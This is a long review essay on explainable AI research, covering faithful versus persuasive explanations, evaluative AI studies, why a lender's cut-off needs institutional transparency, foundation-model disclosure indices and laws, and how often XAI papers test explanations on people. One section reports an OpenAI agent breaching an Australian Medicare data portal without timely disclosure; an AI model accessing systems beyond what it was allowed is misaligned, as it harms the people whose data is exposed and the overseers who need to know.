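Most of these studies show which explanations people give or accept, not which are accurate. Miller says that truth is necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient, yet also suggests that a less likely explanation might sometimes be better if it is more convincing and we want people "to act in some positive way". Simplicity and agreement with what people already believe might even count for more than likelihood when the aim is to create trust. This is risky advice to give a lender, because the lender would decide what counts as positive.

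*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) rejects the idea that explanations should be intuitive. Researchers often present images in which their method highlights the part of an object that a person would look at, as if this showed that the model could be trusted. If they adjust the method until its results look right, it may end up reflecting human expectations instead of the model. Adebayo and colleagues found this problem in some of the saliency maps they tested.

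People often give good reasons for a decision instead of the actual ones, but *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* argues that XAI should meet a higher standard.

Explanations that people like can do harm when the model is wrong. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that the features that make an explanation persuasive could also lead users to trust an untrustworthy system. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds that people already tend to defer to machines, so a convincing but poor explanation may lead them to follow advice that harms them.

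But an explanation can also be faithful to the model and still useless to the user. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that identifies fake reviews, found that explanations that reveal a model's internals may seem opaque or arbitrary to users. Explanations based on how people explain things seemed more useful to them, but these may have little to do with what the model did.

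People's preferences are not a reliable guide to what helps them understand. Miller describes an experiment by Todd Kulesza and colleagues with software that recommended songs. Explanations that covered all the causes but were partly wrong improved people's understanding more than correct but incomplete ones, though they also reduced trust. This fits badly with the advice to cite only one or two causes, although Kulesza and colleagues also warned against overwhelming people.

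For the loan formula, we can avoid the conflict by first listing everything that is true about the decision, then using psychology to choose what to tell the applicant. "Your debt is the reason we refused you and approved the other person" is both true and easy to accept. With a neural network, the first step is the difficult one, because nobody has a complete list of true statements to choose from and we can't get one from psychology.

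### Simplifications that help people understand

Some philosophers think the demand for faithfulness is too strict. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), Páez argued that the purpose of an explanation is to make a model or decision understandable to the people concerned. Researchers therefore need an account of what it means to understand a model, or their methods will have no clear goal. Páez wants a pragmatic account. One pragmatic test is whether people can use what they have learned. By that test, our applicant understands the refusal if they can tell which record to dispute or which debt to pay off.

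If understanding is the goal, an explanation may not have to match the model exactly. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, compares explanation software with idealisation in science. Physicists often calculate as though surfaces had no friction, which is false but helps them understand how objects move. A talk abstract, *Idealization and Explainable AI*, likewise claims that "when things go well" the simple model used as an explanation is an idealised picture of the opaque one. The argument is a reply to critics such as Rudin, who object that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere.

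The reply needs a way to tell acceptable falsehoods from misleading ones. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) agrees that science has never demanded strict fidelity to the truth, but tries to separate idealisations from deceptive explanations.

This is difficult because the same simplification can mislead one person and be harmless for another. The first LIME explanation of the loan formula left out the extra deduction, so it misled the applicant about the effect of paying off the debt. A regulator who only wanted to know whether debt counts for more than income would still get the right answer from it.

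The comparison with physics also has a limit. Physicists know that they have ignored friction and can put it back when it matters, but an applicant who reads a letter can't tell what it leaves out. Idealised explanations are therefore safer for specialists who can check them against the model.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a different way of helping people make decisions with AI, and introduces it with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends the answer, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller thinks most explainable AI behaves like Bluster. This includes contrastive explanation, because it defends the machine's answer against the alternatives.

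Miller thinks this approach often fails because people either ignore recommendations or follow them even when they are wrong. Explanations don't help much, since many people barely read them. Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", is modelled on Prudence. It shows the evidence for and against each option, and doesn't necessarily recommend one. It draws on studies of experts, who tend to narrow down the options by intuition and then examine each one. Good experts look for evidence on both sides.

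Miller intends the method for serious, infrequent decisions for which a person is accountable. It might suit a loan officer considering a large business loan, but not a lender processing 10,000 small applications. The method also helps the officer rather than the applicant, who would still need a reason for the outcome.

At a talk, all but three of more than 100 people said they preferred Prudence, but this again shows only what people like. Miller also describes experiments on "cognitive forcing", such as making people decide before they see the AI's answer. Cognitive forcing slightly reduced their reliance on wrong advice, but participants liked it least.

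Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version of evaluative AI using a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a fact x, it is

weight = log [ P(x if h is true) / P(x if h is false) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose that 40 per cent of people who defaulted had high debt, compared with 10 per cent of those who repaid. High debt then has a weight of log 4, or 1.39, in favour of default. Suppose also that 20 per cent of defaulters had held the same job for ten years, compared with 40 per cent of those who repaid. A long-held job then has a weight of log 0.5, or −0.69.

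If the two facts are independent within each group, their weights add up to about 0.69, the natural log of 2, so together the facts double the odds of default. If one borrower in 20 normally defaults, the odds rise from 1:19 to 2:19, a chance of just under 10 per cent. The officer can see both facts and decide whether the risk is worth taking.

Le and colleagues asked people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. A second saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence about all three prices. The third group made the most accurate decisions. They followed wrong advice less often than the first group, but were slightly more likely to reject good advice. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the method to images in a tool that shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

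Kornowicz (2024) got a less encouraging result in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. In this experiment, 375 people in Germany each estimated four strangers' chances of earning more than the median income, using 20 facts about each stranger. The Brier score below is the average squared error of the estimates, so lower is better. Always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25.

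| Help from the AI | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The last group represents evaluative AI. It had the worst average score, but the differences between groups could easily have arisen by chance. About 63 per cent of its members opened the evidence on both sides every time. When asked how they had decided, people in the group mentioned an average of 1.6 facts about the strangers, compared with 3.1 among people who had no AI. Kornowicz suggests that the AI may have led people to do less of the thinking themselves, which is what Miller hoped to prevent.

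The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Le and colleagues used six facts about each house and displayed the evidence automatically. Kornowicz took the evidence from SHAP and let people choose whether to look at it. The AI was also not much better than the participants, so even people who used it well had little to gain.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured how much evidence people needed before saying yes. They asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Those who had help got it from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so Benk and Miller also calculated each person's threshold for saying yes:

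c = −½ [ Z(H) + Z(F) ]

H is the share of real themes the person accepted, F is the share of false themes they accepted, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower c means the person needs less evidence to say yes. Compared with people who had no help, c was 0.19 lower for those who saw a recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation. It was 0.09 lower for those who saw evidence without a recommendation, a difference that could have been due to chance. This last group also took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

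Knowing more about the task did not protect people from this shift. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but their participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so loan officers might behave differently. If officers react the same way, those who see a "high risk" label will need less evidence to refuse someone. The lender would then turn away more people who would have repaid and accept fewer who would default, and its overall accuracy might not change.

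## The argument that institutions, not only models, must be made transparent

A loan officer who starts refusing people on less evidence has changed the threshold for refusal, probably without noticing. The hypothetical lender's threshold is written down, but an applicant can read the formula and check all four possible scores without learning why the lender chose a cut-off of 65.

People decide what a model should aim at, which records it should use and where the cut-off should be. Some sociologists and legal scholars think that explanations of models generally leave out these decisions and the people who make them. The explanations also leave out whether anyone who learns about the decisions can do anything about them.

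### Why the cut-off is 65

No applicant to this lender can score between 60 and 70, so a cut-off of 61 or 70 would produce the same decisions as 65. A cut-off of 60 would also admit people whose only problem is high debt. Whether the lender should admit them depends partly on money. If it earns g on each loan that a borrower repays and loses l on each default, it breaks even on a group whose default rate is

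p = g / (g + l)

Suppose 15 per cent of people with high debt and a good income would default. A lender that earns £1,000 on a good loan and loses £4,000 on a bad one breaks even at a default rate of 20 per cent, so it would gain by lowering the cut-off to 60. If it loses £9,000 on a bad loan, it breaks even at 10 per cent and does better to keep refusing these people, even though the formula and the scores are the same.

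Profit is also only one possible goal. A lender owned by its members might accept a small loss to help more of them, or a manager might have kept the cutoff at 65 because the previous manager used it. The choice of cutoff matters to our applicant, who would score 60 after finding a better-paid job.

| Choice | What the applicant can learn from the formula | What they would have to ask the lender |
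|---|---|---|
| Goal | Nothing | Is the score meant to predict repayment, profit or something else? |
| Data | Income and debt count | Who supplied the debt figure, and how much debt is "high"? |
| Deductions | Their size | What evidence supports the extra 30 points? |
| Cut-off | Nothing | Who set it, on what estimates, and who can change it? |

### The limits of looking inside

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten limits of transparency. It disputes two assumptions that people who call for transparency often make: that seeing inside a system will let them understand it, and that understanding it will let them govern it.

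For the loan, the most important limit is that disclosure may change nothing if nobody has the power to act on it. Ananny and Crawford give the example of the data broker industry, which has so far been powerful enough to resist calls for openness. They add that disclosure can expose vulnerable people to harm, bury important facts under trivial ones, and suggest a false choice between total secrecy and total openness. It can also leave oversight to individuals, and it does not reliably build trust. Professionals may resist it to protect their expertise.

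The remaining limits concern understanding. People can see how a system is built without knowing how it behaves, and even the makers of some systems do not fully understand them. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with complete access could not say exactly what had gone wrong. Systems also change, so a published description goes out of date.

Ananny and Crawford conclude that we should look across a system instead of inside it. They use "system" to mean code and data together with the people, institutions and habits around them. They support this conclusion with a pragmatist theory, which holds that truth comes from relations and not from revealing what was hidden. A reader can reject that theory and still accept the practical point. The loan formula subtracts 30 extra points regardless of anyone's relation to it, but inspecting the formula won't show who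 could remove the deduction.

Ananny and Crawford use examples to illustrate ten ways transparency can fail, but they do not measure how often it fails. They accept that holding a system to account may require access to its code. The Houston teachers needed access to the code and the data behind the scores, but they also needed a school district willing to correct mistakes.

Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, make the related argument that holding an algorithm accountable requires a "critical audience". Even if the lender published its reasons for choosing 65, somebody would still have to be able to question them and make the lender answer. A regulator or a consumer group might manage this, but a single refused applicant probably could not.

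### Knowing a rule and knowing why it is justified

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) extend Jenna Burrell's account of opacity by separating two problems that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if people cannot understand its rules even when they can inspect them. It is nonintuitive if people can understand the rules but cannot see why they would make sense.

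Suppose a lender's model takes 10 points off the score of anyone who applies on a Tuesday. The rule is easy to understand, and repayment records might support it. But most people would not know whether it was reasonable, and a better description of the rule would not help them.

Selbst and Barocas argue that American credit laws, the GDPR and the methods of explainable AI deal almost entirely with inscrutability. These laws and methods describe the rule and leave people to judge it by intuition. Intuition works when a reason is obviously good or obviously bad. But machine learning is most valuable when it finds real patterns that nobody would have thought of, and intuition is little use for judging those.

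They would therefore ask for an explanation of how people developed the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. For the Tuesday rule, we would want to know whether the developers tested it on data from a different year and whether they checked who applies on Tuesdays. If most Tuesday applicants had weekend jobs, the rule might be penalising a kind of work. For the cut-off, we would want to see the default rates and costs the lender assumed, and whether it considered 60.

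This is close to what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, but it also requires developers to record much of this information as they work, because it never appears in the finished model.

An obvious weakness of the proposal is that careful people can document every step and still produce an unfair rule. Selbst and Barocas say only that evidence of "due care and thoughtfulness" can sometimes justify a model. A regulator would still want to compare the lender's account with what happened to its borrowers.

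### Social transparency

In *Expanding Explainability*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021) turned the idea of looking across a system into a feature that could be shown on a screen, which they call social transparency. It shows the users of an AI system who else in their organisation has dealt with its recommendations, and what they did, when and why.

"Expanding Explainability: Towards Social Transparency in AI Systems" describes interviews about an imaginary AI product with 29 people who use or work on AI systems. Participants played a salesperson quoting a client a price for some software. The AI recommended a price and gave a technical explanation for it. The screen also showed what colleagues had done with earlier recommendations and why, such as wanting to keep a valuable customer during the pandemic.

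Participants said this context helped them judge when to rely on the AI and made them more confident in their decisions. It also showed them whom to ask for advice. They worried about privacy, copying influential colleagues, having too much to read and whether busy staff would bother to write the notes.

The people interviewed could see a use for such information, but they were not setting real prices, so the interviews do not show that it leads to better decisions. In lending, it would help loan officers first. An officer who learned that a colleague overrode a refusal in March because the debt record was out of date might check the next applicant's record more carefully. The applicant would never see the colleague's note, which might contain someone else's private details. But the lender could publish answers to the same four questions about the cut-off without revealing anything about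 its customers.

### What AI developers disclose

If the lender bought a large language model, another company would have made some of the choices behind the lender's decisions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much such companies reveal. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. The index began in 2023, and the December 2025 edition is the latest on Stanford CRFM's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

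Companies can earn one point for each of 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Some indicators concern the company itself, such as how it organises its staff, who reviews a model before release and whether it protects whistleblowers.

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies. Seven submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. The companies then saw their draft scores and could dispute them or disclose more, which raised the average by almost 10 points.

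The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The averages for selected topics show where companies are most secretive.

| Topic | Average share of points earned |
|---|---|
| Size and make-up of the training data | 15% |
| How much and for what people use the model | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26% |
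| Risks | 32% |
| Monitoring after release | 43% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |

Only four of the 13 companies evaluated their model's risks before releasing it and published the results at release. None adequately disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the tests of the model's abilities, so a high test score may partly reflect questions the model had already seen.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because Wan and colleagues kept only 9 indicators unchanged, revised 36 and wrote 55 new ones. They also made some stricter. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for saying that its model was capable of "text generation". Other evidence of a decline in transparency is better. The share of companies they approached that agreed to submit reports fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025,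 and AI21 Labs stopped publishing figures for computing power and energy that it had disclosed the year before.

IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. It does not show that IBM behaves better than its competitors, because the index measures only disclosure. The index also does not cover a lender that builds a product on someone else's model, so our applicant could not learn anything from it about the number 65.

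### Disclosure laws and the Medicare breach

Some disclosure is now required by law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the strictest requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They can withhold some details to protect trade secrets or security.

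The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, keep technical documents ready for regulators and inform the companies that build on their models. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

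Both laws require the company to be transparent, and both send some of the information to officials instead of publishing it. That fits Kemper and Kolkman's argument, since an official can ask questions and demand answers, though a law can still direct information to the wrong audience.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

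It is unclear whether either law would have brought the news to Australia sooner. Companies must report incidents to authorities in California and the EU. California's definition of a critical incident also mostly covers death, injury, catastrophic risk or a model that deceives its own developer, and the European definition requires serious harm. A breach with minor effects in Australia might not have met either definition.

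Explaining the agent's behaviour would not have helped the Australian government in July, because the government did not know there was anything to explain. It needed a company that had a duty to inform it. OpenAI had earned 71 per cent of the points for monitoring after release in the 2025 index, well above average. Companies earn those points by publishing policies and procedures, which do not guarantee that a government will hear about a particular breach in time.

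### What different groups want to know

People who receive disclosures differ in what they can find and use. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 ordinary users of generative AI, 94 people who build it or put it into products, and 56 policymakers. Participants rated the importance of 13 features, such as citations, privacy information and independent audits, and then said whether an AI tool they used offered each one.

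Smith and colleagues converted the importance ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage of people who said the feature was available.

| Group | Importance | Availability | Gap | Current practice reflects their needs "very well" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 82 | 47 | 35 | 28% |
| Builders | 84 | 65 | 19 | 53% |
| Policymakers | 83 | 60 | 23 | 49% |

The three groups wanted much the same things, above all accuracy and privacy, but users were much less likely to think they were getting them. The largest gap Smith and colleagues report for users, 55 points, was for indications of how confident the AI was in its answer. Among users, 29 per cent knew of the system card, a developer's description of a system's tests and risks, compared with 73 per cent of builders.

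These gaps are rough, because subtracting a percentage from an importance rating combines two different kinds of measurement. The survey also recorded only what people believed was available. Smith and colleagues left out people who answered "don't know", and 121 of the 400 could not say whether anyone had independently audited their tool. The researchers recruited the policymakers mostly through their own contacts, so this group may not be typical.

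People also wanted different things for different tasks. When users imagined asking an AI about their health, the share who put limits on its proper use among their three most useful features rose from 12 to 44 per cent. When builders imagined choosing between models for a product, the share who picked at least one feature about governance, such as audits or training data, rose from 56 to 77 per cent.

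People can want an audit to exist without wanting to read it, just as passengers want somebody to inspect aircraft. The health scenario, in which only 4 per cent of users chose independent audits, is therefore weaker evidence against making institutions more transparent than it first appears. In a focus group, users also asked where companies kept their data and "Who is going to hold them responsible?", which no explanation of a single answer could tell them.

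Smith and colleagues also object to calling a law "transparency legislation" when it mainly makes companies label AI and its output. Their examples are Article 50 of the EU AI Act and California's SB 942. Knowing that something came from AI was a priority for about a third of the policymakers but only 13 to 15 per cent of users and builders.

### Too much paper and too little responsibility

Disclosing more can leave people knowing less. Ananny and Crawford describe organisations that answer a request for records by printing everything, leaving the incriminating page somewhere in hundreds of reams of paper. Even an honest lender could overwhelm its applicants with a 90-page account of its credit policy. The sensible response is to give the full account to a regulator and a few lines to the applicant, saying who set the cut-off, how to question it and where to complain.

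Disclosure can also become an excuse. A lender that has published its cut-off could say that applicants knew the terms and should have gone elsewhere. This assumes that applicants have time to compare lenders and that another lender would accept them, and neither may be true for someone with a low income and high debt. Ananny and Crawford trace the assumption to a view of the public as well-informed shoppers. Having lenders report to an authority instead spares applicants this work, but it helps only if the authority has the staff and the will to read the reports and act on them.

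The documents may also become a formality. Smith and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 32,000 model cards, short descriptions of a model and its limits, that found the information often lacking and uneven. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Responsible AI work has become more professional and routine, and companies increasingly use guidelines and documentation, but staff often still lack the training and support to do it well. Deng and colleagues want regulators to put "substantive accountability" ahead of procedural compliance. Most of the studies relied on interviews and only two used controlled experiments, so they are better evidence of what staff find difficult than of which rules would work.

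One test of whether a document is useful or just a formality is whether a reader could use it to find a mistake. "The cut-off reflects our appetite for risk" fails this test because nothing could contradict it. "We assumed that 15 per cent of these borrowers would default, that a good loan earns £1,000 and that a bad one costs £9,000" passes, because an auditor can compare those figures with the accounts and work out whether they support refusing people who score 60.

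### What engineers could build

Engineers can fairly complain that "look across the system" is too vague to build from. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) try to be more practical by treating explanation as a design process, asking who needs the explanation, what they need explained and how to deliver it. They distinguish developers, operators such as bankers, validators such as auditors, and the subjects of decisions, and match these groups with suitable methods. For example, counterfactuals suit bankers, auditors and customers, while sparse autoencoders suit developers.

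This advice is useful for choosing a method, but all six kinds of method that Dhar and colleagues classify explain the model. A lender could follow their table exactly without ever telling anyone why the cut-off is 65.

Engineers could still build much of what the argument requires. For every decision, the lender's software could store the version of the formula, the cut-off in force, the source of each record and the person responsible for correcting it. It could require anyone changing the cut-off to enter a name, a date, the alternatives considered and the estimates behind the choice. It could also show auditors how many more people the lender would have approved with a cut-off of 60.

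None of this needs new research, and most of it would work as well for a neural network as for a one-line formula. Engineers cannot make managers enter their real reasons, or make the lender correct the applicant's debt record when it turns out to be wrong. Those tasks fall to managers, regulators and courts.

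## Whether explanation research really neglects social science

The complaint that explainable AI neglects social science can mean that researchers don't test explanations on people, that they don't use existing theories of explanation, or that they study models and ignore the institutions that use them. Any of these could be true without the others. One researcher might show refusal letters to 200 loan applicants without having read any psychology. Another might design the letters around Lipton's Difference Condition and never show them to anyone. Both could do this work without asking who set the lender's cut-off at 65.

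Most of the published counts concern testing. A low figure there doesn't show that researchers ignore psychology, let alone sociology or law.

### Seventeen papers from a reading list

The organisers of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI asked researchers to suggest related papers for its website. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) used the resulting list of 23 to find out how much the field drew on social science. They set aside a survey of psychological research and judged five other papers off topic, which left 17.

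A paper scored one point if at least one of its references reported experiments on how people explain things, and two if it also based its method on such research. Four papers scored one point, one scored two, and eleven scored zero. The remaining paper cited an article that nobody could find. Miller and colleagues also checked whether each paper had tested its explanations on people. Four had, ten had not, and three were reviews or position papers with nothing to test.

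Their paper-by-paper results show no overlap between the four papers that tested on people and the five that drew on the relevant research, although two of those five had nothing to test. The paper that introduced LIME was among the four. Miller and colleagues praised it because Ribeiro and colleagues had worked out for themselves, through a series of experiments, how people judge explanations. The only paper on the list that did both was about how machines might learn concepts and was one of those judged off topic.

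Miller and colleagues called this a light scan, and it supports only weak conclusions. Even if the list had been a random sample, four tests in 14 papers would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 12 and 55 per cent. The scoring also counted only experimental research on explanation, so a paper that built on Lipton's philosophy or the law of due process would have scored zero.

### How many papers test on people

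A "test on people" can mean very different things. In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim distinguished three levels of evaluation, and researchers still use their scheme:

- In application-grounded evaluation, the people who would really use an explanation carry out the real task. Loan officers might use it to decide actual applications.
- In human-grounded evaluation, ordinary people do a simplified task. Volunteers might read an invented refusal and say which change would have got the applicant the loan.
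- In functionally grounded evaluation, a computer measures some property of the explanation, such as its faithfulness, and nobody has to read it.

Tests with people cost more, and researchers often start with simplified ones. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a team that wanted to help conference organisers match papers with suitable reviewers. The team first ran a study with substitute users and tasks.

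Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) give the lowest estimate of how often researchers test explanations with people, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus, a large database of research publications, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. A narrower search for terms about testing on people left 253. They read those, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254, had evaluated explanations with people.

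Suh and colleagues present their work as a much larger version of the 2017 scan, but they misreport the scan's result. They write that none of the 23 papers included empirical testing, although four of the 17 on-topic papers did.

The team's figure of 0.7 per cent is probably too low. The narrower search looked in titles and abstracts for "human", "user" or a similar word, followed closely by one of seven terms, such as "experiment", "test", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" is not one of the seven, so an abstract that mentioned "a user study with 200 participants" would not have qualified unless it also contained a matching phrase. Nor would one that mentioned "interviews with users", because the words come in the wrong order. The team therefore counted 18,001 papers as untested without reading them. Nora Smith, a member of the team, told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that asking whether a paper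 used human evaluators should be easy but "gets messy real fast".

Other searches have found many more user studies. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) lists 220 papers with user studies up to July 2022, 84 of them from 2021. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) found 52 publications that tested saliency maps on people, and saliency maps are only one family of methods. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found.

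Suh and colleagues anticipate this objection and point out that even if their search had missed nine out of ten user studies, the share would be only 7 per cent. That is correct, but the denominator remains a problem, because many of the 18,254 papers probably use explanation software without proposing any. When *Multiplex coupling* (2026) mapped 3,488 articles with explainable AI in their titles, the themes included brain tumours, plant diseases, remote sensing and financial fraud. A plant scientist who runs SHAP on a disease classifier is not necessarily claiming that anyone else will understand the result.

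Counts that start from a narrower set of papers are more informative. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They also checked smaller samples from CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language). Suh and colleagues cite two more reviews, by Meike Nauta and colleagues and by Lindsay Wells and Tomasz Bednarz.

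| Papers counted | Number | Share that tested on people |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 reading list, without reviews and position papers | 14 | 29% |
| Explainable reinforcement learning (Wells and Bednarz) | 25 | 32% |
| Leading AI conferences (Nauta and colleagues) | about 300 | about 20% |
| NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR (Moshkovitz and colleagues) | 617 | 11% |
| CVPR 2025 (Moshkovitz and colleagues) | 79 | 19% |
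| ACL 2025 (Moshkovitz and colleagues) | 108 | 20% |
| All of Scopus (Suh and colleagues) | 18,254 | 0.7% |

The figures from Moshkovitz and colleagues need some caution, because a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the papers and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent. With only 25 answers checked across 20 questions, we can't tell how well the model recognised user studies. Its answers were also based only on each paper's own description of the work.

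Even so, apart from the Scopus figure, the counts agree fairly well. Between about a tenth and a third of papers test explanations on people, depending on which papers are counted. The claim that researchers don't test on people is therefore true of most papers, but "fewer than 1 per cent" is far too low.

The same survey gives a better reason for concern. In 77 per cent of the 617 papers, or about 475, the main contribution was a new method. Fewer than 70 papers included a user study, so at most about one in seven of the new methods came with one.

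### The quality of the user studies

Pičulin and colleagues object mainly to how researchers conduct user studies, so a higher count would not satisfy them. Most of the 607 papers described studies that others could not reproduce, and most did not discuss their limitations. Most also had no baseline, meaning a group of participants who saw no explanation or an existing kind, and no placebo explanation. A placebo looks like an explanation but contains no information about the decision. If applicants are as satisfied with "We considered your application carefully" as with a letter about their debt, their satisfaction does not show that they learned anything from the letter.

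Suh and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the 128 papers they examined. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and many used students instead of the pilots or doctors the system was meant for. Some only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse explanation.

User studies have become common faster than standards for them. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) describes them as the current gold standard, but complains that researchers adopted them without clear guidelines and tend to reuse questionable procedures. This makes the results hard to compare. In about half the publications in the review of saliency maps, the user study was an add-on to a technical paper. Researchers who run such a study have an interest in their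 method doing well, though the study may still be sound.

Psychologists have long experience of designing experiments with people, so they could help here even if their theories of explanation turned out to be useless. The complaint that explanation research neglects this experience is more practical, and better supported by evidence, than the usual complaint that it neglects their theories.

### Whether researchers use theories of explanation

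User studies don't necessarily draw on the psychology of explanation. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 papers from leading conferences in AI and human-computer interaction (HCI), all of which had tested explanations on people. The papers cited many technical methods, such as LIME and SHAP, and often the GDPR, but only a few works on cognition. Rong and colleagues conclude that user evaluations contain "hardly any insights from cognitive or social sciences".

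Larger citation studies give a more mixed picture. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, collected 5,199 papers from 2022 and earlier and sorted them by field. A growing share had authors from at least two disciplines. Computer scientists writing about explainable AI cited psychologists' work on the subject more often than psychologists cited theirs, but they cited medical researchers' work less often than medical researchers cited theirs.

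This counts against the idea that computer scientists ignore psychologists altogether, but the database's subject categories are unreliable. Jacovi's list of the psychology papers that computer scientists cite most includes two technical papers on attribution methods for neural networks, which the database had labelled as psychology. Miller's survey of social science is listed under computer science, so someone who learned about contrastive explanation from it and cited nothing else would not count as citing psychology or philosophy.

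Citations to law are much more concentrated. One article, *Accountable Algorithms*, received 44 per cent of the citations that computer scientists in Jacovi's collection gave to law. The published percentages are consistent with a total of only 54 such citations. Here too, some citations to law may have been mislabelled, since *The Right to Explanation, Explained* appears under economics. But computer scientists seem to know psychology considerably better than law.

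Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, started from Jacovi's collection and added papers that cited, or were cited by, more than one paper in it. This gave them 20,604 papers connected by 306,668 citations. Software then sorted the papers into groups that cited one another heavily. For any two groups A and B, Cunningham and Greene measured the transfer of knowledge as

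p = citations between A and B / (papers in A × papers in B)

Suppose A has 50 papers and B has 100, so there are 5,000 possible citations. If ten papers in A each cite ten papers in B, then p is 100/5,000, or 2 per cent.

Between 2000 and 2010, the groups of papers that did most to connect the others came from psychology, statistics and computer science. Cunningham and Greene call these the foundations of explainable AI. They found that large groups of recent papers drew on each of the three foundations only to a limited extent, which varied by topic. Recent groups on computer vision relied more on newer work. Among the groups on fairness, those on hate speech and gender bias cited the foundations less than one on discrimination did.

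So explanation research neglects statistics and older computer science as well as psychology. Computer scientists seem to overlook their own field's past, which counts against the view that they are loyal to their discipline and closed to others.

Comparing psychology with statistics is not quite fair, though. People who use regression rarely cite whoever invented it, so statistics can influence a paper without appearing in its references. Research on how people choose between causes hasn't become part of every computer scientist's training the way statistics has, so a paper that cites none of it probably doesn't use it.

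Cunningham and Greene also predicted how often each pair of groups would cite each other, based on how similar their texts and citation habits were. Some pairs had far fewer links than predicted. One was the group on contrastive explanation and a group on chatbots and dialogue, even though Miller and Hilton both treat explanation as a kind of conversation. Another was a group on medical images and one on idealisation, mental models and understanding.

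More recent evidence suggests that work on the social science of explanation is now commonly cited. *Multiplex coupling*, which covers articles up to 2025, groups references that tend to be cited in the same papers. Its largest group contains surveys and conceptual papers on explainability and work on the social sciences of explanation.

But researchers can cite a paper in an introduction and then ignore it. Of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues picked out, 11 cited the 2017 paper by Miller, Howe and Sonenberg. Six of those 11 tested their explanations on people, about the same proportion as among the rest. Eleven papers are too few to prove anything, but they don't suggest that reading the complaint changes what researchers do.

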